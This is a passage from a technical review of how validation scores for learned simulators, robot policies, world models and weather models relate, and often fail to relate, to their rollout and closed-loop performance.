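$$\frac{E_{\text{full}}^{A}}{E_{\text{full}}^{B}} = \frac{E_{\text{short}}^{A}}{E_{\text{short}}^{B}} \times \frac{G_A}{G_B} .$$

A model that starts with half its rival's error stays ahead unless its error grows by more than twice the rival's growth factor. If every model's error grew sevenfold, their ranking would not change, but all of them might be useless. On the flow with a moving structure, Walrus stayed in first place with 32 training simulations, even though its error rose from 0.11 to 0.74.

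Ranking first can also mean very little once errors level off. On the controlled cylinder with 16 training simulations, Walrus had less than a quarter of Poseidon's error over the short window (0.15 compared with 0.64). Over the full window, Walrus still ranked first, but the two errors were nearly equal (1.1662 and 1.1667).

### Flow past a cylinder

The wake behind a cylinder repeats regularly, and with enough training data some models predicted it almost perfectly over short rollouts. The table gives their errors after training on 64 simulations.

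| Model | Short window | Full window | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.0043 | 0.0147 | 3.4 |
| GPhyT | 0.0054 | 0.6907 | 128 |
| Walrus | 0.0359 | 0.5678 | 16 |
| DPOT | 0.0393 | 0.4999 | 13 |
| DeepONet | 0.0425 | 0.0819 | 1.9 |
| Poseidon | 0.1984 | 0.7187 | 3.6 |

FNO and GPhyT had almost the same short-window error, but GPhyT's full-window error was 47 times FNO's. DeepONet's short-window error was eight times GPhyT's, yet its full-window error was only about an eighth of GPhyT's. With 16 training simulations, DeepONet, DPOT and Walrus had nearly identical short-window errors, between 0.0421 and 0.0426, but their full-window errors were 0.056, 8.4 and 0.70 respectively. More training data did not always reduce long-range error. Going from 16 to 64 simulations cut GPhyT's short-window error to a fifth, while its full-window error rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

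Park and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it may be phase drift. The test flows have the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers in the dataset (a measure of how fast the flow is relative to the fluid's viscosity), and how fast a wake oscillates depends on that number. A slightly wrong frequency would barely affect the short window, but the phase error would grow over a longer one. The models also produce different numbers of frames per call, so some may feed their outputs back fewer times over the same window. The result is therefore not evidence that training from scratch is generally better for long rollouts. In 21 of the 24 combinations, at least one fine-tuned model beat both models trained from scratch.

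Model rankings can also reverse between one-step error and error at the end of a rollout. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) compares three networks on simulations of magnetised fluids from *The Well*. A U-Net had the lowest one-step error but the highest error at the end of the rollout, 0.90 compared with 0.63 for a Fourier network and 0.59 for the paper's own design.

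One-step loss can also rank two models correctly but badly understate how much they differ in long rollouts. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, trained two kinds of weather model with and without skip connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Removing these connections raised the one-step validation loss by only about 5% in the first model and 11% in the second. In long rollouts without them, both models lost the seasonal cycle. For air temperature near the ground, this happened within 78 days in the first model and 8 days in the second.

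### Choosing a checkpoint

In Park and colleagues' benchmark, five of the six trained models use the checkpoint with the lowest one-step validation loss. Walrus uses the checkpoint with the lowest error in multi-step validation rollouts. Walrus had the lowest full-window error in 16 of the 24 combinations, and its error never exceeded 1.4. But its median $G$ was 2.70, above the median for all models combined.

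Neither figure shows whether choosing checkpoints by rollouts helps. Walrus is also the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, and has its own pretraining data, so its low errors could have other causes. Its high $G$ is also ambiguous, because a low initial error raises the ratio. To find out, researchers would need to save the checkpoints of one training run, choose one by each rule, and compare the two on new data. Park and colleagues did not run this test and leave the question open.

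Work on climate emulators, which are learned models of the atmosphere that run for years or decades, has come closer to such a test. *ACE* (2023) trained five copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Their validation losses were very similar, but their biases in long climate runs differed by up to a factor of four, depending on the variable. With a later version, *ACE2-SOM* (2024), skill in five-year simulations typically peaked before epoch 15 (the 15th pass through the training data), although the training loss could still be falling at epoch 30.

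*ACE2* (2024) ran eight five-year simulations after every epoch and kept the checkpoint with the smallest average bias. Twelve simulations starting in different decades later proved to give a better estimate of a model's climate skill.

Even a five-year rollout can be too short to show that further training is making a simulator worse over longer periods. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the five-year error levelled off by epoch 20 in all four training runs. Over 81 years, the error from the worst starting point kept growing as pre-training continued, and in two of the runs it exceeded 1.5 kelvin by epoch 120. Subsequent fine-tuning was stable in all four runs.

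In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) used one-step validation loss to choose among 150 epochs of pre-training, then five-year rollouts to choose among 20 epochs of fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they hid some of the input variables at random during training. This raised the validation loss throughout but lowered the error in five-year rollouts from about epoch 20 onward. In 46-year rollouts, it reduced the error in global air temperature over the test years from 0.40 to 0.27 kelvin. They attribute the higher loss to the difficulty of predicting from incomplete inputs. If they also hid variables during validation, the losses with and without hiding measure performance on different tasks and shouldn't be compared.

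How long a validation rollout has to be depends on the system. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* compared a simulator trained with teacher forcing to one trained on rollouts. The teacher-forced simulator had 0.90 times the error of the rollout-trained one after one prediction step, 1.5 times after 24 and 5.0 times after 368. By the eighth step, about a sixth of a second, it was worse on 19 of 20 trajectories. A very short validation rollout would therefore have been enough to choose the better method, but not to show whether either simulator was good enough. After two seconds, the rollout-trained simulator's position error was 0.51 metres, while assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres.

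In the fluid simulations of *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, the network with the smallest error over the first 100 prediction steps blew up after step 140.

Choosing a checkpoint by its rollouts can also be unreliable. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) reports that ten-year climate bias varied more than medium-range forecast error, both between training runs and from epoch to epoch. The checkpoint with the lowest bias may therefore rank first partly by chance. Averaging the weights over recent training steps reduced the epoch-to-epoch variation somewhat.

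Test data can also leak into the choice of checkpoint. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) examines how well ocean emulators trained on one climate reproduce the ocean's response to another. The skill of emulators trained on a pre-industrial climate collapsed late in training, and their correlation with the true response in the Atlantic fell to about zero. The researchers reported earlier checkpoints instead of the one with the lowest loss, but because they had discovered the collapse from the test data, they limited their conclusions to broad patterns.

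*Machine Learning Accelerated Plasma Simulation through Physics Guided Time Jumps* (2026) describes a more basic filter, in which only 17 of 190 checkpoints of one plasma model completed both development simulations without failing. The researchers used one of their two evaluation cases to help choose the final checkpoint, so only the other is an independent test.

Completing a run is also weak evidence of accuracy. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used small networks to replace a calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter in a simulation of a collapsing star. One version, which returned uncertain cases to the original solver, never crashed, but its density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps.

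Without that safeguard, the number of steps before a crash varied greatly between nearly identical networks. Two checkpoints whose one-step errors differed by 2.95% survived 56 and 397 steps. Thümmler and Kuroda call this pair an anecdote, but survival also varied widely when they retrained their best method. The original network survived 2,625 steps, while five networks trained with new random seeds survived between 666 and 1,862. They conclude that developers should choose a network by running it inside the simulation and compare several training runs of each method.

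### Correlations that come from differences between groups

Thümmler and Kuroda also compared one-step error with survival across 14 networks. Networks with larger errors tended to survive longer (rank correlation +0.73), but this reflected a difference between two groups. Networks trained only on the dense core of the star had large errors on the common test set and survived for about 75 steps, while those trained on the whole star had small errors and survived for only about 21. Controlling for group brought the correlation to −0.04, so one-step error gave no usable information about which network in a group would last longest. The growth of error over an offline rollout did not predict survival either.

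A pooled correlation can also make a measure look more useful than it is. This matters for semigroup error, a check that Shikhman (2026) proposes in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators* for models that can predict over different lengths of time.

### Semigroup error

Let $\hat f_t(u)$ be the model's prediction of the state a time $t$ after state $u$. For a physical system with fixed laws and a fully known state, predicting two hours ahead must give the same result as predicting one hour ahead twice. Mathematicians call this the semigroup property. Semigroup error measures how far the model departs from it:

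$$\frac{\lVert \hat f_t(\hat f_s(u)) - \hat f_{s+t}(u)\rVert}{\lVert \hat f_{s+t}(u)\rVert} .$$

Suppose a model predicts that a quantity of 1 will fall to 0.5 after one hour and 0.3 after two. If its one-hour prediction always halves the input, applying it twice gives 0.25 instead of 0.3, so the semigroup error is 0.05/0.3, or 17%. The calculation needs starting states but no true later states, so it avoids long reference simulations, which can take a lot of compute.

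Shikhman tested eight small models on two one-dimensional equations, the heat equation and Burgers' equation for a simple viscous flow. Across all test trajectories, the rank correlation between semigroup error and rollout error was 0.635. Within individual models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.59. Some of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between models and equations.

Semigroup error was hardly better than one-step error at detecting differences between models, which is what a developer choosing a model needs. When the eight models are ranked by their published averages, the rank correlation with rollout error is about 0.57 for semigroup error and 0.55 for one-step error. This difference is not meaningful with only eight models. Two Fourier networks for the heat equation had the same semigroup error, 0.093, and nearly the same one-step error, but rollout errors of 0.585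 and 0.956.

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026), a larger follow-up, found a pooled correlation of 0.84 across three equations. Within each equation, the correlation was 0.09 for heat, 0.46 for advection (a pattern carried along by a steady flow) and 0.06 for Burgers' equation. The pooled correlation is high mostly because some equations are harder than others.

Training models to reduce semigroup error did not reliably help either. For advection, Shikhman compared models with similar validation accuracy, some trained with a penalty on semigroup error. The penalty made the models more self-consistent, cutting semigroup error from 0.231% to 0.156%, but it raised the error on rollouts four times as long as the longest training interval from 0.89% to 1.03%.

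A model that returns its input unchanged has zero semigroup error, since predicting no change twice is the same as predicting no change once. Many simulators predict only one fixed time interval. Their semigroup error is also always zero, however inaccurate they are, because they can reach a later time only by being applied repeatedly.

A large semigroup error is more informative, but it does not necessarily mean that the model has learned badly. In Somalwar and colleagues' example with a hidden variable, the repeated one-step forecast and the direct forecast disagree even though each is the best possible from its input. The disagreement correctly indicates that a rollout will fail. Outside influences that change over time, such as the seasons in a climate model, can cause a false alarm unless both forecasts receive the same information about them.

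## Comparisons of validation scores with results for robot policies and world models

A robot's closed-loop run has no correct sequence to be compared against, so researchers compare a policy's validation loss with its reward or success rate. Even among policies with almost identical weights, the one with lower validation loss can have a lower reward or success rate.

### Neighbouring checkpoints with very different results

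*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) is the cleanest demonstration that policies with nearly the same validation loss can earn very different rewards. Block, Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. To make the problem as easy as they could, they used a deterministic simulator and expert, networks large enough to copy the expert exactly, and training data from 900 runs of 1,000 steps each. Validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward over a 1,000-step run jumped up and down. Between checkpoints only a weight update or so apart, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum while the validation loss changed by less than 1% of its range.

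To map this sensitivity, they took a checkpoint that walked well and computed two gradients, each on a random batch of 32 training examples. They shifted the weights by small multiples of the two gradients to make a 201 by 201 grid of policies, and ran each policy from the same 20 starting states. Validation loss changed almost linearly across the grid, but reward changed erratically, with good and bad policies side by side.

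The swings persisted when every update used newly recorded expert runs, so overfitting to a shortage of data was not the cause. Across 278 variations of the training procedure, changes to the architecture, network size or dropout didn't stop the swings either. Much larger batches, a steeper decay of the learning rate and averaging the weights all helped. Each reduces the noise in the weights that comes from estimating gradients on a few examples at a time. This noise hardly affects a single prediction, but its effect grows over a long run.

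Averaging was the most effective remedy and costs very little. Alongside the weights $\theta_t$ at training step $t$, the developer keeps a running average,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

and uses the averaged copy as the policy.

Block and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a policy that has a single weight. The policy works if the weight is close enough to its best value and fails completely otherwise, as a walker falls over once it leans slightly too far. Each training step pulls the weight towards the best value and adds some noise. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the noise has variance 1, and the policy fails when the weight is more than 0.03 from the best value. The weight is then typically off by 0.07, and the policy fails at about two thirds of training steps. Averaging with $\gamma = 0.0001$ reduces the typical distance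 to 0.007, and the policy fails at about one training step in 50,000. If the validation data contain the same noise, averaging lowers the squared-error loss by only half a percent, from 1.005 to 1.00005, even though the policy goes from usually failing to almost never failing.

The effect on the simulated walker was smaller but still large. For one six-layer transformer, the average reward varied by 65% of the expert's level over the middle half of training, compared with 10% for the averaged copy. Both had a final validation loss of 0.014.

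By the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen to zero, most networks walked as well as the expert without averaging, so the swings matter most to a developer who stops early or keeps the learning rate high. They were much milder for two of the other simulated robots. In a language model trained on children's stories, neighbouring checkpoints could continue the same opening in different ways, but Block and colleagues measured only how much the texts differed, which doesn't show whether some were worse than others.

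### Eighty-two checkpoints on a real arm

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared 82 checkpoints over 930 runs of a low-cost robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball placed alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned only from these demonstrations, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained weights. The main validation score was action error, the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's over 25 held-out demonstrations.

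The table gives rank correlations between action error and success. A negative value means that lower error went with higher success. "Trimmed" recordings leave out the idle moments before the demonstrator first moves.

| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation across all checkpoints | Expected from the amount of data alone | Among models trained on the same amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
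| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Lower error was correlated with higher success for every policy, but possibly only because training on more demonstrations improves both. To check, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it had trained on. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones. There was no clear correlation among models that differed only in their random seed.

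Comparing different types of policy by action error would have been misleading. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, so policies with higher error were generally more successful. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

This ranking contains only five entries, and a random order would give a correlation of +0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The errors are also averaged over different numbers of future actions, 100 for ACT and 24 for Diffusion Policy, and actions further ahead are harder to predict. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly, since Cowling scored both over 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%.

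### An arm that never starts

Almost all of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 came from runs in which the arm never left its resting position. Over the whole study, this happened in 47% of runs with SmolVLA and 96% of runs with untrimmed Diffusion Policy. It never happened with ACT or π0.5.

The policy fails in its starting position, before any mistake of its own has changed its input, so this is not compounding error. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the failure, because the demonstrator always moves eventually, and they can even favour a policy that has it. Suppose a demonstrator waits for one second, which gives 30 nearly identical camera frames, and starts to move on the last of them. A policy that holds still whenever it receives such a frame is right 29 times out of 30. The next recorded frame shows the arm already moving, so the policy can continue correctly from there, but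 on the robot it never starts the movement and so never receives that frame.

Cutting the idle moments from the training recordings raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, although its validation scores became slightly worse. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the trimmed validation data contain different frames. Lighting also affected the results, because the robot ran in dimmer light than in the recordings. When trained on the untrimmed recordings, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

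Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that demonstrators' reliance on the past matters more than compounding errors in deciding how many actions a policy should carry out before its next observation. For example, a demonstrator's decision to move may depend on how long they have already waited, which the latest one or two images don't show.

Among SmolVLA runs in which the arm moved, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.81. The correlation between action error and how often the arm started was only −0.18. Cowling concludes that validation is informative once the arm starts. The −0.81 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it again combines models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Action error follows the number of demonstrations almost perfectly for every policy, so the amount of data may explain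 this correlation too.

Action error and validation loss can also move in opposite directions. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise from corrupted actions, and their validation loss measures how well they do so at every noise level. This loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the actions they produced stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, but ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the recommendation is untested.

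### Errors at the moments that decide a task

To move a bottle, a robot has to align its gripper precisely for the grasp, but it can then carry the bottle along many different paths. Carrying takes longer than grasping, so harmless differences in the path can make up most of the average error.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore count only errors made during critical intervals, such as when the robot is grasping, inserting or aligning an object. An AI agent marks these intervals by inspecting the videos, without examples from the task. The method also smooths the predicted actions as the robot's software would, and allows for small differences in timing.

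For 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.87 for the new measure and −0.61 for raw error over whole demonstrations. Restricting raw error to the critical intervals, without smoothing or timing adjustments, gave −0.78. The policy with the lowest raw error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, whereas the new measure picked the best one. The correlations depended strongly on what differed between the policies:

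| What differs | Policies | Raw error | Critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the network that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Huang and colleagues found that raw error ranked policies perfectly when they differed in length of training, but nearly in reverse when they differed in amount of data. Cowling found the opposite for data, with error falling steadily as demonstrations were added. The reason for the difference is unclear. Cowling's policies learned one task from up to 200 demonstrations, while Huang and colleagues used 20% to 100% of about 10,000 demonstrations of 49 tasks.

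A random ranking of three policies is perfect one time in six, so the table rows with only three policies are weak evidence. The smoothing and timing settings were also the ones that worked best on these same 27 policies, although nearby settings did almost as well.

Each comparison on real robots involved four policies. Critical-interval error ranked the policies perfectly in four of eight comparisons, and raw error did so in one. Both measures had a correlation of only +0.40 when the robot had to unplug something in an unfamiliar environment. In that task and one other, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations, so the error partly reflected differences in personal style.

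### One fatal error in a good average

Even within the critical intervals, a mistake the policy could recover from counts as much as one it could not. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) shows why this matters with two example policies. Policy A copies the demonstrator almost perfectly, except for one movement that breaks a cup, while Policy B is slightly off throughout but completes the task.

Suppose, for illustration, that A has an error of 0.01 at 99 steps and 1 at the remaining step, while B has an error of 0.15 at all 100 steps. The mean squared error is 0.010 for A and 0.023 for B, so a developer who relied on mean squared error would choose A, the policy that breaks the cup.

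The RACE score starts from a tolerance $\eta_t$ for each situation, based on how much the actions in successful demonstrations differ when the situation is similar. An error $\delta_t$ within the tolerance costs nothing, and a larger one lowers the score for that step:

$$p_t = e^{-\max(\delta_t/\eta_t - 1,\;0)} .$$

The score for a whole demonstration is the average of a running product,

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_1 p_2 \cdots p_t .$$

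The full method scores different kinds of movement, such as translation and rotation, separately and then combines the scores. With a tolerance of 0.2, policy B scores 1. If A's large error comes at step 20, its running product drops from 1 to 0.018 and stays there, which gives a score of 0.20. If the error comes at step 80, the score is 0.79, because a serious mistake counts against the rest of the run, as in Ross and Bagnell's argument.

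Kim and colleagues tested the idea by adding noise to a policy that puts a lid on a box. Mild noise throughout the task raised the mean squared error by about 2.5%, and lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1%. Stronger noise, added only while the robot aligned the lid, raised the mean squared error by the same amount but lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%.

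Kim and colleagues then used the score to rank checkpoints on eight simulated two-handed tasks. For each task, they used ten training runs with 12 checkpoints each, and tested each checkpoint 200 times. They reversed the sign of the errors, so +1 is a perfect ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for mean squared action error. It was 0.60 for a measure from *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). That measure gives the part of a predicted action that no combination of nearby expert actions can reproduce.

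The average for validation loss combines correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 on six tasks with correlations of −0.40 for making coffee and −0.89 for sorting cans. On two of those six tasks, it ranked checkpoints better than RACE did. RACE's main advantage is that it never failed badly, with a lowest correlation of 0.59. Validation loss ranked checkpoints better than mean squared action error did on six of the eight tasks, so Cowling's preference for action error over loss may not carry over to other tasks.

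In 1,800 runs on real robots, Diffusion Policy checkpoints with lower validation loss tended to perform worse. Validation loss ranked π0.5 checkpoints moderately well, and RACE was more accurate than validation loss for both policies.

Varying the tolerance by situation contributes more to RACE's correlation than using a running product. On four of the simulated tasks, using one fixed tolerance for all situations lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.42, while replacing the running product with a plain average lowered it to 0.63. The main results use settings chosen separately for each task; with shared settings, the average correlation over several kinds of validation data fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

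RACE still scores predictions made from true inputs, so it can't show whether a policy would recover from its own errors. It might also fail to detect a policy that never starts moving the arm. Just before a demonstrator moves, similar moments in other demonstrations include both stillness and movement, so RACE's tolerance could be wide there.

### Objective mismatch in world models

A world model's predictions are useful to a planner only if they lead to good actions. Developers train such a model to predict one step accurately, but what they want from it is good control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for this gap. A model can be accurate on average but wrong near the states a task requires, or the reverse.

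*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) adds controlled noise to models of a task that involves fetching a key and opening a door. Among 48 versions, models whose total errors agreed to within 1% differed in success rate by 60 percentage points. Success depended only on the noise in the variables relevant to the task. A separate model, trained on random actions, had small errors in every variable, but its planner never reached the goal because the model had not learned that picking up the key means carrying it.

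Measuring error over several steps doesn't remove the mismatch between validation error and task performance. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting of a reaching task, halving a factor that scales the model's response raised its five-step error but improved closed-loop success. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a published world model, the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error of the three compared was the worst at planning towards distant goals, although differences in how much past information the models received could also explain this.

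Some planning failures have little to do with prediction. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that a prediction network 81 times larger had a lower validation loss but could not guide a robot arm towards more distant targets. They also replaced the learned model with the simulator, whose predictions are perfect. With a planner that looked five steps ahead, success fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped. The planner chose actions that brought the arm and objects closer to the target within five steps, but a good plan may first have to move them away from it.

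### Planning that fails while the model improves

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained world models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. At every step of the game, a planner tried hundreds of 25-step action sequences in the model and carried out the first action of the best one.

In one training run, the planner's average return rose to +153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Of eight runs that differed only in random seed, five collapsed. With the same seed and configuration, the final average return was −32 on one model of graphics card and +158 on another. In one comparison of five runs, the run with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

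Multi-step error did not predict collapse either. In a later set of 12 runs, the error in the total reward predicted over several steps generally fell during training, including in runs that collapsed.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a way to predict the collapse without running the planner in the game. They calculated 27 measures for each of 17 training runs and summarised each measure by its average, final value, largest fall and trend, which gave 108 possible predictors. With so many candidates and so few runs, some will fit well by chance, so they compared the correlations they found with the strongest correlation that any candidate reached when they shuffled the outcomes at random.

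None of the 108 candidates passed this test. The best candidate, the trend in the reward error, had an absolute rank correlation of 0.82 on the original runs, but on 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

In earlier versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that the reward observability fraction could select good checkpoints. This is roughly how much of the model's reward prediction depends on parts of its internal state that also affect the next 25 predicted observations. Its correlation with return was −0.71 in the single run they first analysed but ranged up to +0.79 in other runs, and they have withdrawn the claim.

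Why planning collapses is still unknown. A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it may choose those for which the model predicts too much reward. Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for this overestimation, but it did not consistently distinguish collapsing runs from healthy ones. The models did badly underestimate the penalty for crashing, predicting a reward of −7 to −10 twenty-five steps ahead instead of the true −100, but this also happened in healthy runs.

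With only 17 training runs, a correlation had to exceed a threshold between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the comparison, to pass the test, so the test could have missed a moderately useful predictor.

### What the sample sizes allow

These studies vary different things, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

| Study | What differs between the models | Models in each ranking |
|---|---|---|
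| Cowling | Amount of data and random seed, or type of policy | 10 to 20, or 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Architecture, size, data and length of training | 27 in all, 3 to 6 by type of difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Length of training | 12 in simulation, 10 on real robots |
| Smolyanskiy and Shock | Training run | 17, then 12 |

Huang and colleagues, for example, got their perfect ranking by length of training from checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart, whereas Block and colleagues compared policies one update apart.

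The number of test runs also limits how strong a correlation can be. Suppose the true success rates of several models are near 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and a validation score predicts them perfectly. With ten test runs per model, the typical error in each measured success rate would be 16 points, and the score's correlation with the measured rates would be about 0.53. With 30 test runs it would be 0.74, and with 200 it would be 0.94.

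Most of Cowling's checkpoints had ten test runs, and the action errors of SmolVLA models trained on the same data differed by only about 1%. The lack of correlation across random seeds is therefore weaker evidence against validation than the reversed rankings in Kim and colleagues' simulations, where every checkpoint had 200 test runs.

The small number of test runs can't explain all the disagreement. Cowling retrained two untrimmed Diffusion Policy models with weight averaging. The new models' action errors were within 1.5% of the originals', but the arm started in 12 of 20 runs with the new models and in 2 of 20 with the originals. Cowling tested the two sets on different days, and each model came from a separate training run, so the averaging may not have caused the difference.

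## Records of weather models and AI agents in use

Forecasters can test weather models every day by comparing each forecast with the weather that follows. AI agents have no such routine check, but since 2025 METR has published estimates of how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### From six hours to ten days

A typical learned weather model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 prediction steps. Developers train the model mostly on single steps, then fine-tune it on its own rollouts, often gradually lengthening them. Lam et al. (2023) trained GraphCast on rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days, so the last seven days of a ten-day forecast extend past the longest rollout it trained on.

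Even the starting state of a weather forecast depends on earlier predictions. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so weather centres take a recent short forecast (the background), correct it with new observations, and start the next forecast from the result (the analysis). *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which neural networks do both the forecasting and the correction. Each six-hour forecast becomes the background for the next analysis, in a continuous cycle. Earlier systems of this kind were trained on backgrounds from conventional models but had to use their own forecasts in operation. The paper calls this mismatch exposure bias.

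To avoid it, Xu and colleagues trained both networks together on sequences of four to six cycles. A sequence started from an empty atmosphere would have taken more than ten cycles to settle, so they started from stored forecasts of different ages, which contain different amounts of accumulated error.

Observations can keep such a loop from drifting. In the basic recurrence, if each step multiplies the existing error by 1.05 and adds 0.01, the error reaches 26 after 100 steps. If observations removed half the error at every cycle, it would level off at about 0.01, though real observations also add errors of their own. FuXiWeather2 ran in a loop with observations for a year, after a ten-day start-up period.

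A ten-day forecast gets no new observations after it starts. Xu and colleagues compared FuXiWeather2's ten-day forecasts with those of HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FuXiWeather2 was more accurate on 91% of the measures. Its effective lead time was 9.75 days for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard summary of large-scale weather patterns. Forecasters usually consider a forecast of this height useful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal norm have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures.

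Part of FuXiWeather2's lead over HRES may exist before the first prediction step, because the two systems start from different analyses and FuXiWeather2's were more accurate near the surface. The lead therefore doesn't show that errors grow more slowly in FuXiWeather2. Starting both models from the same analysis would test error growth better. Blurring in its forecasts could also lower a learned model's error.

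### Why long-range training blurs forecasts

Suppose a storm will be over one of two towns in five days, with equal probability. A forecast of a full-strength storm over one town is exactly right half the time and wrong at both towns otherwise, so its expected squared error is 1. A forecast of a half-strength storm over both towns always has a squared error of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours the half-strength forecast, even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

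Fine-tuning on long rollouts pushes the model towards the average of the possible outcomes. This blurs forecasts several days ahead, when many outcomes are possible, but has little effect at six hours, when the outcome is nearly certain. The squared error falls even though the forecast contains no new information. The averaging also weakens storms in the forecast, and a physics-based model is not subject to the same pressure.

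FuXiWeather2 was trained on absolute error, which favours the median instead of the average. The median can remove a storm that the average would only weaken. If a storm is equally likely to be over any one of three towns, the median for each town is no storm, so the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error has no storm at all. The effect may be small for FuXiWeather2, because its training sequences covered at most about a day and a half and included new observations at every cycle.

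Probabilistic training has the model produce several different forecasts from the same starting state. A common loss is the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent forecasts from the model and $y$ is what happened. Lower is better. The first term penalises errors, and the second gives credit for variety. In the two-town example, the true value for either town is 0 or 1. A model that always forecasts 0.5 has a score of 0.5, while one that forecasts 0 or 1 with equal probability has a score of 0.25. Under squared error the order reverses, with 0.25 for the blurred forecast and 0.5 for the sharp one. Users who want the lowest squared error can still average the sharp forecasts afterwards.

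When developers calculate this score separately for each place, it doesn't measure whether the forecasts for different places are consistent with each other. A model that forecast storms over both towns half the time, and over neither the other half, would score as well as one that always forecast a storm over exactly one town, with each town equally likely.

Probabilistic training doesn't guarantee stable long rollouts either. Lehmann and colleagues ran ECMWF's learned model AIFS far beyond its usual forecast range and found that AIFS-CRPS, the version trained on the continuous ranked probability score, blew up earlier than the ordinary version.

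### Errors in the starting state

Even a perfect model's forecast would diverge from the real weather, because the analysis it starts from is never exact and the atmosphere is chaotic. A real forecast also contains errors that the model adds at each step.

Researchers isolate the effect of the starting state by running one model twice from slightly different states. The model's own errors are nearly the same in both runs and mostly cancel, so the growing difference between them shows how the model amplifies an error in its starting state.

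*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports how starting errors of different sizes grew in a learned weather model. When the errors were about as large as those in real analyses, the model behaved much like a physics-based one. But it failed to reproduce the very fast early growth of much smaller errors, and that growth limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. A learned model can therefore be accurate in daily use, yet someone relying on its rollouts to study predictability would wrongly conclude that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely.

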